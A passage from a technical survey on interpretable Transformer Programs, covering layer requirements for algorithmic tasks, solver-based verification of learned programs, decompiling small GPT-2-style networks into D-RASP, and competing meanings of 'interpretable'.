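| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 0 | V |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Addition | n + 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | V | V |

Addition needs more layers as the numbers get longer. For n-digit numbers, one layer brings together the digits of each column, n layers pass the carries along, and the last layer produces the answer. Ten-digit numbers therefore take 12 layers.

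The frequency-ranking program stays at two layers, but its lookup table has roughly N^V rows, where N is the maximum sequence length and V is the number of symbols. For N = 8 and V = 6, that is 8⁶, or about 262,000 rows. For N = 16 and V = 14, it would be 16¹⁴, or about 72 quadrillion, which makes the program unusable at that size.

These figures show what particular constructions require and are not lower bounds. Addition can probably be done in fewer layers. Fast hardware adders first compute how pairs of columns pass on a carry, then groups of four, then groups of eight. A Transformer Program could do the same with position-based heads and small tables, which would take about five layers for eight-digit numbers instead of ten. No comparable shortcut is known for frequency ranking with two-input tables, so it remains unclear how much of the failure on that task is due to training.

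### Programs that exist but that training doesn't find

Transformers without these restrictions also show a gap between what they can compute and what they learn. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) studied this gap in *ALTA*, using their own programming language and compiler. The compiler turns a handwritten program into transformer weights, as Tracr does. The language has loops, which RASP lacks, because the compiler can reuse the same weights in every layer and let the input determine the number of layers.

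Researchers have written several programs for parity. One works through the string from left to right, one position per layer, and updates a parity bit as it goes. In its best version, each position reads from its left neighbour by relative distance, so the same rule applies at every position. Another uses a single layer to count all the ones and looks up whether the total is even or odd.

Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Some models had shared weights and, in theory, enough layers to learn the step-by-step program. But all of them behaved like the counting program. They could handle some longer strings, but not strings with more ones than they had seen in training.

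A counting program has a separate rule for each total. If no training string contains more than 20 ones, the rule for 21 can be missing without causing any training errors. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an answer on that set. They prove that when a program isn't minimal, the training data leave some of its parameters undetermined, even if the network is also trained on the program's intermediate values.

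The step-by-step program needs only seven rules once everything the training set doesn't require is removed, while the counting program needs 31. Training still favoured the counting program, which has fewer layers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes gradient descent will find short code by itself.

The gap was even larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Shaw and colleagues' handwritten program translates every example correctly but can require 512 layers. They also trained transformers with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, but all generalised poorly to the difficult test sets, and adding layers didn't improve the results.

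These networks were not Transformer Programs, and they failed on inputs unlike their training data, whereas Transformer Programs at length 16 already fail on inputs like those they were trained on. Better discrete optimisation might fix that problem without fixing the failure on unfamiliar inputs.

### Possible ways to larger programs

One remedy is to split a variable with many values into several smaller ones, as Friedman and colleagues did for words. Sixteen positions could become two digits with four values each. A predicate for one digit has only 4⁴ = 256 possible settings, but a head that reads one digit can't identify a single position. Even a head that matched each digit separately couldn't express "previous position", because the first digit of the previous position depends on both digits of the current one. Position 13 is (3, 1), 12 is (3, 0) and 11 is (2, 3), so the first digit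 stays the same from 13 to 12 but changes from 12 to 11. The program would need extra steps to do what one head does now, and a reader would have to recombine the digits.

Relative positions might handle such patterns better. ALTA can restrict a head to attending at a chosen distance, such as one place to the left. In a Transformer Program, this could replace a copying head's 15 branches with one line that works at any length. It wouldn't help with reversal, where the distance is different for every position.

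Larger lookup tables would let one module do more, but each extra input multiplies the number of rows by k. With k = 16, a table with four inputs would have 65,536 rows. ALTA avoids full tables by listing only the rules that matter. The SCAN program has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in each feed-forward layer. But people wrote those rules, while a Transformer Program would have to learn a short list of rules from examples.

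More flexible attention also makes each head harder to read, and there is little evidence yet that it helps with longer inputs. Lai-Dang and colleagues tested their mixed attention only at the original sizes, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and eight for the other algorithmic tasks.

A better search would not make the finished program harder to read, since its form would be the same. So far, the alternative training methods have given mixed results even on short inputs. Constraint solvers, which beat gradient descent on Gaunt and colleagues' small problems, generally slow down on larger ones. Logic gate networks are much larger and also learn discrete choices, but in the original design their connections are random and fixed. Training therefore does not select each gate's inputs, the kind of choice that caused the most trouble in the reversal experiment.

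People can also supply part of the solution themselves. Shaw and colleagues trained feed-forward layers on the intermediate values of their parity programs, with the rest of the network already compiled. When those values came from the relative-position program, the trained network generalised to the longer test strings. Presetting the attention heads had a similar benefit in the reversal experiment. Neither method makes the code harder to read, but both require someone to know much of the algorithm before training starts.

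## What can be done with the code that cannot be done with the weights?

Existing tools for examining code work on a Transformer Program without changes. Friedman and colleagues stepped through one of their sorting programs on a test example in the Visual Studio Code debugger, using breakpoints to pause at chosen lines and inspect the variables. This way, they found a pair of attention heads in which the second-layer head reads a value from the first-layer head. Together, the heads carry a symbol from near the start of the string to later positions, and one from near the end to earlier positions. A programmer can also pause an ordinary transformer between layers, but would see only a long list of unnamed numbers at each position.

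Friedman and colleagues used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to shorten their programs. They also listed which variables each head reads. In their models with three layers of eight heads, most categorical heads in the first layer copy a token, while those in later layers more often copy the output of an earlier head. They also worked backwards from the classifier's weights to see how a program distinguishes locations from organisations.

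These tools help a person see how a program reaches an answer, but showing that the program is right for every input requires a different method.

### Searching for errors with a solver

Lee and colleagues checked their models with TransformerProgramVerification, an open-source project from 2025. It uses Z3, one of the constraint solvers that Gaunt and colleagues had compared with gradient descent. Z3 can prove that no values satisfy a given set of constraints.

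The verifier rebuilds the hard model from its weights and turns each operation into formulas, with the input symbols as the unknowns. It then adds the task's specification in negated form, as a claim that at least one output is wrong. For a histogram program and strings of seven symbols, a simplified query would be:

```
t_1, ..., t_7 ∈ {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}            the input
c_i = number of positions j with t_j = t_i     a numerical head
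y_i = label with the highest total score       the classifier
y_i ≠ correct count, for at least one i        the error
```

If Z3 finds values for t_1 to t_7, they are a candidate counterexample, an input that the program may get wrong. If it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), the program meets the specification on every input the query covers. Z3 can also run out of time or return "unknown", and neither result shows whether a counterexample exists. Each query covers a single input length, so "unsat" for six symbols does not rule out a counterexample with seven.

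Lee and colleagues accept a counterexample only if the extracted Python program gives a wrong answer when run on it. The formulas are a separate translation of the model, so a mistake in them could produce an error that the program doesn't make. When this happens, the verifier excludes the false counterexample and searches again, up to 20 times.

Replaying inputs in Python can't reveal the opposite mistake, in which faulty formulas hide a real error, because an "unsat" verdict comes with no input to run. The verdict therefore depends on the formulas matching the program and the specification matching the task. The specification for frequency ranking, for example, doesn't check how the program breaks ties, so for the input 0112 it would accept 120 as well as the correct answer, 102.

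### A histogram program that could not answer seven

One of Lee and colleagues' histogram programs answered every sampled test input correctly, but the verifier found an input it got wrong. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, the program answered six at every position instead of seven.

The code shows that the numerical head correctly counted seven, but the classifier's labels only went up to 6 because no training example had required a 7. A random string of seven symbols from an alphabet of six has a 1 in 46,656 chance (6/6⁷) of being one symbol repeated, so a training set of about 16,000 strings will usually contain no such string.

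To find out how common such errors were, Lee and colleagues took a second model of the same size, trained with another seed, and ran it on every possible input. The inputs have one to seven symbols, and each symbol can take six values, so their number is:

```
6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ + 6⁶ + 6⁷ = 335,922
```

The model got 42 of them wrong:

| Highest count in the input | Inputs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
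| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

A test set of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from this list has about a 78% chance of missing all 42 errors, so a perfect test score is unsurprising.

The missing label accounts for only six of the errors. The other 36 are on inputs where no symbol occurs more than six times, and 6 was already a label. Training examples like these were scarce, since an evenly drawn set of 16,000 inputs would contain only about ten with a highest count of six.

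Lee and colleagues therefore changed the training data so that 45% of the examples came from a generator that produces high counts. In 60% of these, all the symbols were the same, and in the rest one symbol filled at least half the string. They retrained the whole model with five seeds, and all five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. They ran this check on the hard models, so it applies to the Python code only if the conversion was exact.

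For one of the retrained models, they traced how the code reaches the answer for seven 4s. One head counts seven at each position. A later head adds up these counts over the seven positions and gets 49. The scores at the first position are:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

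The count favours the wrong answer, and the sum of the counts outweighs the count. With six copies, the sum would be only 36. If everything else stayed the same, the correct answer, six, would win by about eight points.

### Sorting and addition

The same approach was much less successful with sorting. For six copies of the symbol 3, the original program returned a 1 followed by five 3s, so it replaced a symbol instead of putting one in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues tried six new mixtures of training data with five seeds each and tested every model on all 19,530 possible inputs. The percentages are the shares that each recipe set for hard examples:

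| Training data | Wrong answers for each of the five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| High counts, 15% | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| High counts, 30% | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| High counts, 45% | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| Inputs like the remaining failures, 30% | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| Both kinds plus varied ordinary inputs, 30% | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
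| Both kinds plus varied ordinary inputs, 50% | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

When 45% of the training examples had high counts, the model from every seed learned to sort six identical symbols but made more errors overall, probably because repeated hard examples had displaced varied ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues then kept a base of distinct ordinary examples and added the hard ones to it. This produced the only model without errors, after about 30 exploratory runs.

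The average for that recipe is worse than for ordinary training, but only because of one seed with 68 errors. Of the other four seeds, three improved and one stayed the same. Five seeds are too few to tell whether the recipe helps. However many attempts it took to find the model without errors, its score can't be due to a lucky choice of test inputs, because it is correct on all 19,530 possible inputs.

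Addition improved the most without becoming correct. Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of each length appear in the training data, so that 55% of the problems had two two-digit numbers. They also changed several other settings:

| | Original | New number lengths | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence accuracy | 2.73% | 58.48% | 76.30% |
| Examples requested | 20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
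| Cardinality | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Heads per layer | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Feed-forward modules per layer | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Epochs | 250 | 250 | 150 |

It is therefore impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the number lengths. The final score may also overstate how well the model handles new problems, because the researchers didn't keep training and test problems separate. At most 12,100 different problems exist, so 50,000 examples must include many repeats.

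The final program still gives 31 for 19 + 22, because it loses the carry from the ones column. It even gets some of the 100 pairs of one-digit numbers wrong. In the version of the task with hint letters, sequence accuracy rose from 39.66% to 84.22%, but that program gives 107 for 9 + 99 because it gets the ones digit wrong, though it carries correctly.

Checks on the best models for the other tasks had mixed results. A double histogram program made no errors on strings of up to seven symbols. The reversal program, which has a sequence accuracy of 99.79%, turns 313 into 333. A Dyck-2 program correctly labels one string invalid, then labels it incomplete after reading the next bracket, even though no further bracket can repair an invalid string.

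### The cost of a proof

The most detailed record of the solver's running time comes from the double histogram task. At a total length of 7 (six symbols and a start marker), the query took 5,923 seconds, about 100 minutes. At a total length of 8, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

There are 6⁶ = 46,656 inputs with six symbols, so the successful query took about an eighth of a second per input. Adding a symbol multiplies the number of inputs by six, so if the time grew in proportion, a query with seven symbols would have taken almost ten hours. The solver therefore seems to have had little advantage over running the program on every input.

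Even the exhaustive check did not include the longest inputs in this model's training data, which have eight symbols. There are 1,679,616 of these, five times as many as all the shorter inputs combined.

A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run. Dyck-2 has about 1.07 billion inputs, which would take more than 12 days to test at 1,000 per second. The verifier found errors at the full training length in programs for both Dyck tasks. Finding an error can be much faster than proving there are none, because one wrong answer is enough. For a larger Dyck-2 model, the solver reached its time limit, and an ordinary test found the error instead.

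### Readable code or just a small model?

Most of these results did not require reading the code. The exhaustive checks for histogram and sorting only required running a model on every input, which would also work on an ordinary transformer if the task had equally few inputs.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a GPT-style model of about 8,000 parameters. The model chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket, and each task has 128 possible inputs. Trying all of them is enough to show that a part of the network gives the right answers. A solver is more useful when the question involves infinitely many cases, such as whether an answer survives every small change to the numbers in the residual stream. This advantage matters less for Transformer Programs, because most of their variables are discrete and can't change by a small amount.

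The solver benefits from simple operations. When Somani replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, the number of logical assertions per connection fell from about 66,000 to 31,000, though the two circuits also differed in other ways. In a model the size of GPT-2, a circuit modified in this way passed all the checks on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. This result covers only the modified circuit on those prompts, not the original model. TransformerProgramVerification also depends on simple operations, but it gets them from the discretised weights and uses the Python code only to replay counterexamples.

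The repairs also depended little on the code. The counterexamples for histogram already showed that the model needed more examples with high counts. For sorting, Lee and colleagues relied on lists of failures and on how much of the input space the training data covered. For frequency ranking, they analysed the code only after changing the training data.

The clearest benefit of readable code was that it explained the histogram error. From the outputs alone, a person could have seen that the program never returned seven, but not that it had counted correctly. Knowing this could also have made the repair simpler. If the head counts the other symbols as it counts the 4s, its output is already the right answer, and a programmer could return it directly instead of using the classifier. Lee and colleagues retrained the model, so they didn't test whether this edit would work.

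### Proofs for strings of any length

Code can also make it possible to prove something about infinitely many inputs, which no exhaustive test can do. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, do this for C-RASP, a variant of RASP in which a program counts how many positions so far meet a condition. This C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets, with `#` for such a count:

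```
opens     = #("[")
closes    = #("]")
violation = opens < closes
balanced  = #(violation) == 0 and opens == closes
```

None of these lines of code refers to a position or a maximum length. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, in which each count becomes a running total. They then use a tool called Kind2 to try to prove that a property holds at every step of every possible input. For example, it can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings. No method can settle all such questions, so some attempts never finish.

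These proofs make it possible to search for smaller versions of existing programs. The search proposes a candidate, and Kind2 either proves it equivalent to the original or returns a string on which the two differ, which guides the next round. With a 300-second limit, this worked for 15 of 18 languages. For balanced brackets, it took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking.

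Most Transformer Programs can't have such a guarantee, because their predicates list positions one by one and are undefined beyond the last. The C-RASP programs come from a search over program text, not from trained networks. Jiang and colleagues know of no way to restrict a transformer so that a C-RASP program could be extracted from it after training.

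## Can an ordinary transformer be decompiled instead?

Huang and colleagues train small ordinary transformers of the same design as OpenAI's language model GPT-2, rather than restricting the network before training. They then rewrite each transformer as a program and shorten it until a person can read it. Their programs are much shorter than those from Transformer Programs, but they only approximate the network, and some networks yield no usable program.

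### Rewriting the network in D-RASP

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), makes `select` and `aggregate` behave like ordinary attention. `select` gives each query-key pair a real-valued score from a table instead of true or false, and `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with a softmax and uses them to average the values. The other two operations are `element_wise_op`, which represents a feed-forward layer, and `project`, which turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

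The program starts with two one-hot variables, `token` and `pos`. The network itself adds them together, so its residual stream at position i is E·token_i + P·pos_i, where E and P hold the learned vectors for tokens and positions. This sum mixes the two variables, but multiplying out the attention score separates them again. If M combines a head's query and key matrices, then:

```
score(i, j) = (E·token_i + P·pos_i)ᵀ M (E·token_j + P·pos_j)

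            = token_iᵀ (EᵀME) token_j  +  token_iᵀ (EᵀMP) pos_j
            + pos_iᵀ  (PᵀME) token_j  +  pos_iᵀ  (PᵀMP) pos_j
```

Each of the four products in brackets is a table. EᵀME, for example, has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is the score for attending from one token to another. Each table becomes one `select` line, and nobody has to work out what the coordinates of the residual stream mean.

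Layer normalisation makes this difficult. Before each head and feed-forward layer, a GPT-2-style network subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so [1, 3] and [2, 6] both become [−1, 1]. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the contributions of the token and the position no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with almost no effect on the output. They prove that if the replacement is exact, some D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In practice, they train the constants and check whether the network still gives nearly the same answers.

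### From 16 million lines to three

The first program is exact under this assumption but far too long. Each head creates a new copy of every existing variable, and it needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into functions with one input each, which doubles the number of variables. With four heads per layer, the number of variables therefore grows tenfold at every layer:

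| Layer | Variables before | Variables after | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 200 | 2,000 | 161,800 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 16,018,000 |

With the output lines, the total is 16,201,616.

Most of these lines have little effect on the answer, and Huang and colleagues find the ones that matter by intervening in the network. They put a trainable gate on every connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training then minimises:

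```
difference from the original network's output
  + λ · expected number of open connections
```

The output difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program, so they try many values.

To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, they first prune connections between whole components. Cutting a connection removes every line that depends on it. They then expand what is left into separate paths and prune again, and finally prune individual pairs of queries and keys.

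The last step replaces the learned tables and functions with entries from a small library where possible. For example, `k == q` selects equal values, and `k == q-1` selects the previous position. If no entry fits, training pushes the numbers in the table towards zero and towards whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original network agree at every scored position. They count a decompilation as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, and they keep the shortest program that meets this threshold.

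### Finding the majority and checking brackets

One network reads a string of bits and a separator, then outputs the more common bit. Its extracted program has three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out),
                     special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means no table affects attention, so every position attends equally to itself and everything before it. For the string 1011, the separator attends to six tokens, including itself and the start marker. Half are 1s and a sixth are 0s. The second line uses these proportions as scores for the answers 1 and 0 and ignores the markers. Since 1 has the higher score, the program outputs 1.

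The code doesn't use positions, and averaging doesn't change which bit is more common, so the same three lines work for strings of different lengths. Decompiling a network that finds the most frequent letter rather than bit gave essentially the same program. This was true for both a one-layer network, whose first program had 56 lines, and a four-layer network, whose first program had 16 million.

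A program for brackets nested at most four deep is only one line longer. It also averages all the tokens so far, and the start marker lets it recover the depth from these proportions. After three opening brackets, the proportions are 3/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for the marker, so the depth is 3. Another opening bracket is allowed if:

```
share of opening − share of closing < 4 · share of start marker
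```

After four opening brackets, both sides equal 4/5, so the program rejects a fifth bracket. This rule doesn't appear in the code. The program contains an `element_wise_op` with no match in the library, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rule from its outputs on sample inputs.

Some extracted algorithms differ from those a person would probably write. One network reverses strings that have no repeated tokens, writing the answer one token at a time after the input. It finds the latest output token in the input and returns the token before it, rather than calculating mirror positions. This would be unreliable if tokens could repeat.

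### Which networks can be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They expected to decompile only the networks that still worked on the longer sequences. Earlier work had proposed that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task, so these networks would be the most likely to have learned such a program.

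The results are largely consistent with this. The main table for algorithmic tasks covers 31 networks, including 11 snapshots from partway through training. Decompiling succeeded for 13 networks, the same 13 that stayed above 90% accuracy at lengths of 101 to 150. None of the networks for binary addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols generalised or could be decompiled.

They also trained one network on each of 17 formal languages, such as brackets with limited nesting. Nine of the 14 networks that generalised could be decompiled, but none of the three that did not generalise could be.

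Repeating the algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds each showed that the link isn't perfect:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Find the majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Solve three interleaved majority problems | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
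| Copy, no repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverse, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Two networks for the interleaved task could be decompiled although they didn't generalise, and at least three networks that copied strings without repeated pairs generalised but couldn't be decompiled. These success rates don't apply to transformers in general, because Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of size and training settings for each task and kept the network that generalised best.

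### What the restrictions buy

The main advantage of a Transformer Program is that it matches its network exactly, whereas a successful D-RASP program may disagree with its network on up to a tenth of inputs. The sorting network was right on at least 97.8% of inputs in every length range, but the program extracted from it was right on only 90%. A programmer who finds an error in the program can't assume that the network makes it too. Replacing tables with library entries can also reduce the agreement, which fell from 92% to 80% for one program that solves the interleaved majority problems.

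D-RASP programs are much shorter, ranging from one line to about 20. The sorting program has five lines, compared with 635 for Friedman and colleagues' best sorting model, and it handles sequences of up to 150 numbers instead of eight tokens. But those five lines don't include the table of more than 22,500 entries that the first line refers to, or the learned function that the third line calls. Across the printed D-RASP programs, library entries replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward operations. A reader has to study heat maps or sample outputs to understand the rest. The sorting tasks also differ. Huang and colleagues' numbers never repeat, and the network writes them out one at a time, so it only has to find the next larger number at each step.

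Decompiling a transformer after training doesn't restrict the training, so it avoids the accuracy lost when soft choices are made hard. The method still needs a network whose layer normalisation can be made linear. Huang and colleagues also developed it for the kind of position vectors that GPT-2 uses, and most current language models represent positions differently.

The approaches also fail differently when training doesn't find a simple algorithm. A Transformer Program can always be converted into code, though the code may be long or wrong, while an ordinary transformer may perform well without yielding a program. For example, Huang and colleagues' parity network was 93.9% accurate on inputs of the lengths it was trained on, but it couldn't be decompiled.

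They regard such failures as information about the network, since a network that relies on rules of thumb may contain no short program to find. To test whether unpredictable behaviour on long inputs caused the failures, they took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and decompiled them using only those lengths. Decompilation succeeded for three. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear left almost no matching answers.

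But decompilation can also fail because of the method. Networks for brackets nested up to two, four and 12 deep could be decompiled, but layer normalisation prevented this for the depth-three network, even though it was perfect at every tested length. It seems unlikely that only depth three lacks a simple algorithm, so a failed decompilation isn't good evidence that a network has none.

Huang and colleagues limit their claim to small models and simple tasks. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, but suggest that parts of one might.

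### Training a network to decompile others

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, treat decompiling as translation. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs and used Tracr to compile each one into transformer weights. They then trained another transformer, with a design adapted from speech recognition, to produce the program from the weights.

On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the decompiler's outputs were identical to the original code and 73% computed the same function. Requiring identical code is stricter than necessary, because different code can do the same thing. For example, `abs(x)` and `x if x > 0 else 0` are interchangeable when x is a count, since counts are never negative. The 73% may somewhat overstate how well the decompiler handles new functions. In a sample of the data, about 60% of programs gave the same outputs as at least one other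 program, so the decompiler had probably seen many of the test functions in training.

The bigger limitation is that compiled weights are sparse and orderly, unlike those an ordinary transformer learns. The decompiler also has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile. Thurnherr and Riesen say that even a RASP program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person some minutes to understand.

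### Replacing attention heads in language models

For larger networks, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, set a more modest goal. They look for programs that imitate single attention heads. They record where a head attends on simple stories, show a summary to another language model and ask it for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. The score for a function is the overlap between its weights and the real ones:

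```
overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)
```

If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

The researchers then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5–10% of the heads.

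Replacing a quarter of the heads decompiles much less than a quarter of the model, because the programs replace only the attention weights. Learned matrices still determine what information each head copies. Many of the best-fitting programs mostly attend to the first token, and some of the heads they replace may do little. In TinyLlama, removing heads worked as well as replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing them worked better than removing them at every proportion tested.

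The programs are also weak explanations of individual heads. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best match in the collection was a program written for some other head. Hayes and colleagues chose each program by how well it reproduced a pattern, which a program can do without using the same information as the head.

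## Does having the exact code mean understanding the model?

Someone with the code of a Transformer Program can run it, read any line and explain particular answers, but may still be unable to say how the program does its task. Whether such a model is interpretable therefore depends on what "interpretable" means.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the term. It distinguishes between understanding a model's parts (decomposability) and being able to work through the whole model (simulatability). For decompiled networks, it also matters whether the decompiled program matches the model and whether anyone can explain why the algorithm works.

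| Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The description gives the same output as the model for every input |
| Decomposable | Every input, variable and calculation has an intuitive explanation |
| Simulatable | A person can work out the output for a given input in a reasonable time |
| Explained | A person can state the algorithm and say why it gives the right answers |

Exact conversion makes the code faithful to the hard model. It also makes many small components easy to understand, such as a head that copies the previous token or a rule that returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1. But some parts have no intuitive explanation even though their code is short. In the bracket program, for example, the value 0 covers both correct pairs and pairs like `)(`.

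How easily a person can simulate a program by hand depends on its size. Each head or feed-forward module requires one lookup at every position, so tracing the two-head program for letters and numbers on an input with eight positions takes 16 lookups, which a person can do in a few minutes. A program with a total of 96 heads and feed-forward modules takes 768 lookups for an input of the same length. At ten seconds per lookup, that is more than two hours, and the person would still have to add up the classifier's scores.

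Lipton notes that a decision tree can be large and still quick to use, because each input follows a single path from the root to a leaf. A Transformer Program has no such single path. Only one branch of each function applies to a given value, but every function runs, and the classifier can use all the results.

He also considers whether people understand the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Transformer Programs have no similar guarantee, and their accuracy can depend heavily on the random seed.

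### Sorting by adding up clues

A person would probably sort a string with a general rule, such as placing each symbol after all the smaller ones. This rule works for any length and alphabet, and it is easy to see why.

The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined uses what they call "a variety of heuristics", and the classifier adds up the evidence from them. For instance, one head treats a 4 anywhere in the input as evidence that the answer at positions 3 to 6 is 4.

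How good this evidence is depends on the position. Suppose the input consists of six random symbols from 0 to 4 and contains at least one 4. After sorting, a 4 is the correct answer this often:

| Position in the sorted string | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strings with a 4 there | 2% | 13% | 47% | 100% |

At position 6 the clue is conclusive, because the largest symbol always comes last. At position 3 it is almost always misleading, since a 4 belongs there only if the string contains at least four of them. But the classifier uses the same weights at every position, so this head raises the score for 4 equally at all four positions. Other variables have to correct for this. The position variable can partly do so by lowering the score for 4 at early positions, and other heads supply clues about other symbols.

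Broadly, the program combines clues about which symbols are present and where they are likely to go. This description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the program sorts more than 99% of positions correctly. Explaining that requires knowing how all the clues combine for each kind of input. Friedman and colleagues found both "brittle heuristics and sensible strategies" in the programs for the algorithmic tasks, and the brittle ones may work only because others correct them.

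A program can be correct on every input without anyone knowing how it works. Lee and colleagues trained a sorting model with 60 heads and feed-forward modules. An exhaustive test proved it correct on all 19,530 possible inputs, but they did not work out how it sorts.

### A ranking program that counts correctly

Lee and colleagues looked more closely at two frequency-ranking programs, one trained on ordinary data and one on data with more ties. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and each has 96 heads and feed-forward modules.

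For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1. The first program returns 4, 4, 1. Part of the explanation lies in a numerical head with this rule:

```
if position in {1, 2}:  return token == "4"
```

At the first two positions, the head counts the 4s in the input and correctly gets four. At the second position, the classifier's scores for the correct answer and the program's answer are:

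| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of four | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer, 3, would score slightly higher than 4. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers the score for 3 about six times as much.

The code also shows why this count is a poor clue at the second position. An input has at most seven symbols, so a symbol that occurs four times must rank first. The count should therefore favour 4 at the first position and rule it out at the second. But the count and the classifier's weights are the same at both positions, so the count contributes equally to the scores at each. Only other variables can distinguish the two positions, and for this input their effect is too weak.

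This is a good explanation of why 4 scores higher than 3, but not of the whole decision. The answer 1 also scores higher than 3, with 10.887, so the correct answer, 3, comes third. Lee and colleagues don't report how much the count contributes to the score for 1, and the count may also affect later components. Subtracting the count's direct contribution therefore doesn't show what the program would do without that head.

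The second program returns 4, 1, 1 for the same input. Its corresponding head correctly counts two 3s, but this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.129 and raises the score for 1 by 2.142. The final scores are 13.771 for 1, 13.766 for 4 and 9.036 for 3, so the program came within 0.005 of repeating the first program's wrong answer. The count explains why 3 lost to 1, but the choice between 1 and 4 depended on a tiny difference between two sums of many terms.

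Lee and colleagues say their analysis explains individual errors but does not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program. One reason is that the components interact. A count can affect the answer both directly and through lookup tables, which may follow different branches for different inputs.

Another possible reason is that there is no general ranking algorithm to recover. The model behind the first program ranked all the symbols correctly in only 16.45% of test inputs. If the model relies on many partly successful rules, a complete explanation may not be much shorter than the code.

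### Readable lines and an unreadable whole

Friedman and colleagues argue that each program is a collection of readable features through which a reader can trace how information flows. They concede that a program as a whole can be unintuitive, and that as programs grow, one might question whether they are easier to understand.

Critics can reply that a program can be hard to understand even if each line is readable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that nobody can work out a rule-based model's decision in their head if it depends on a very large number of simple rules. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a decomposable model is simulatable only if a person can reason about it as a whole. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

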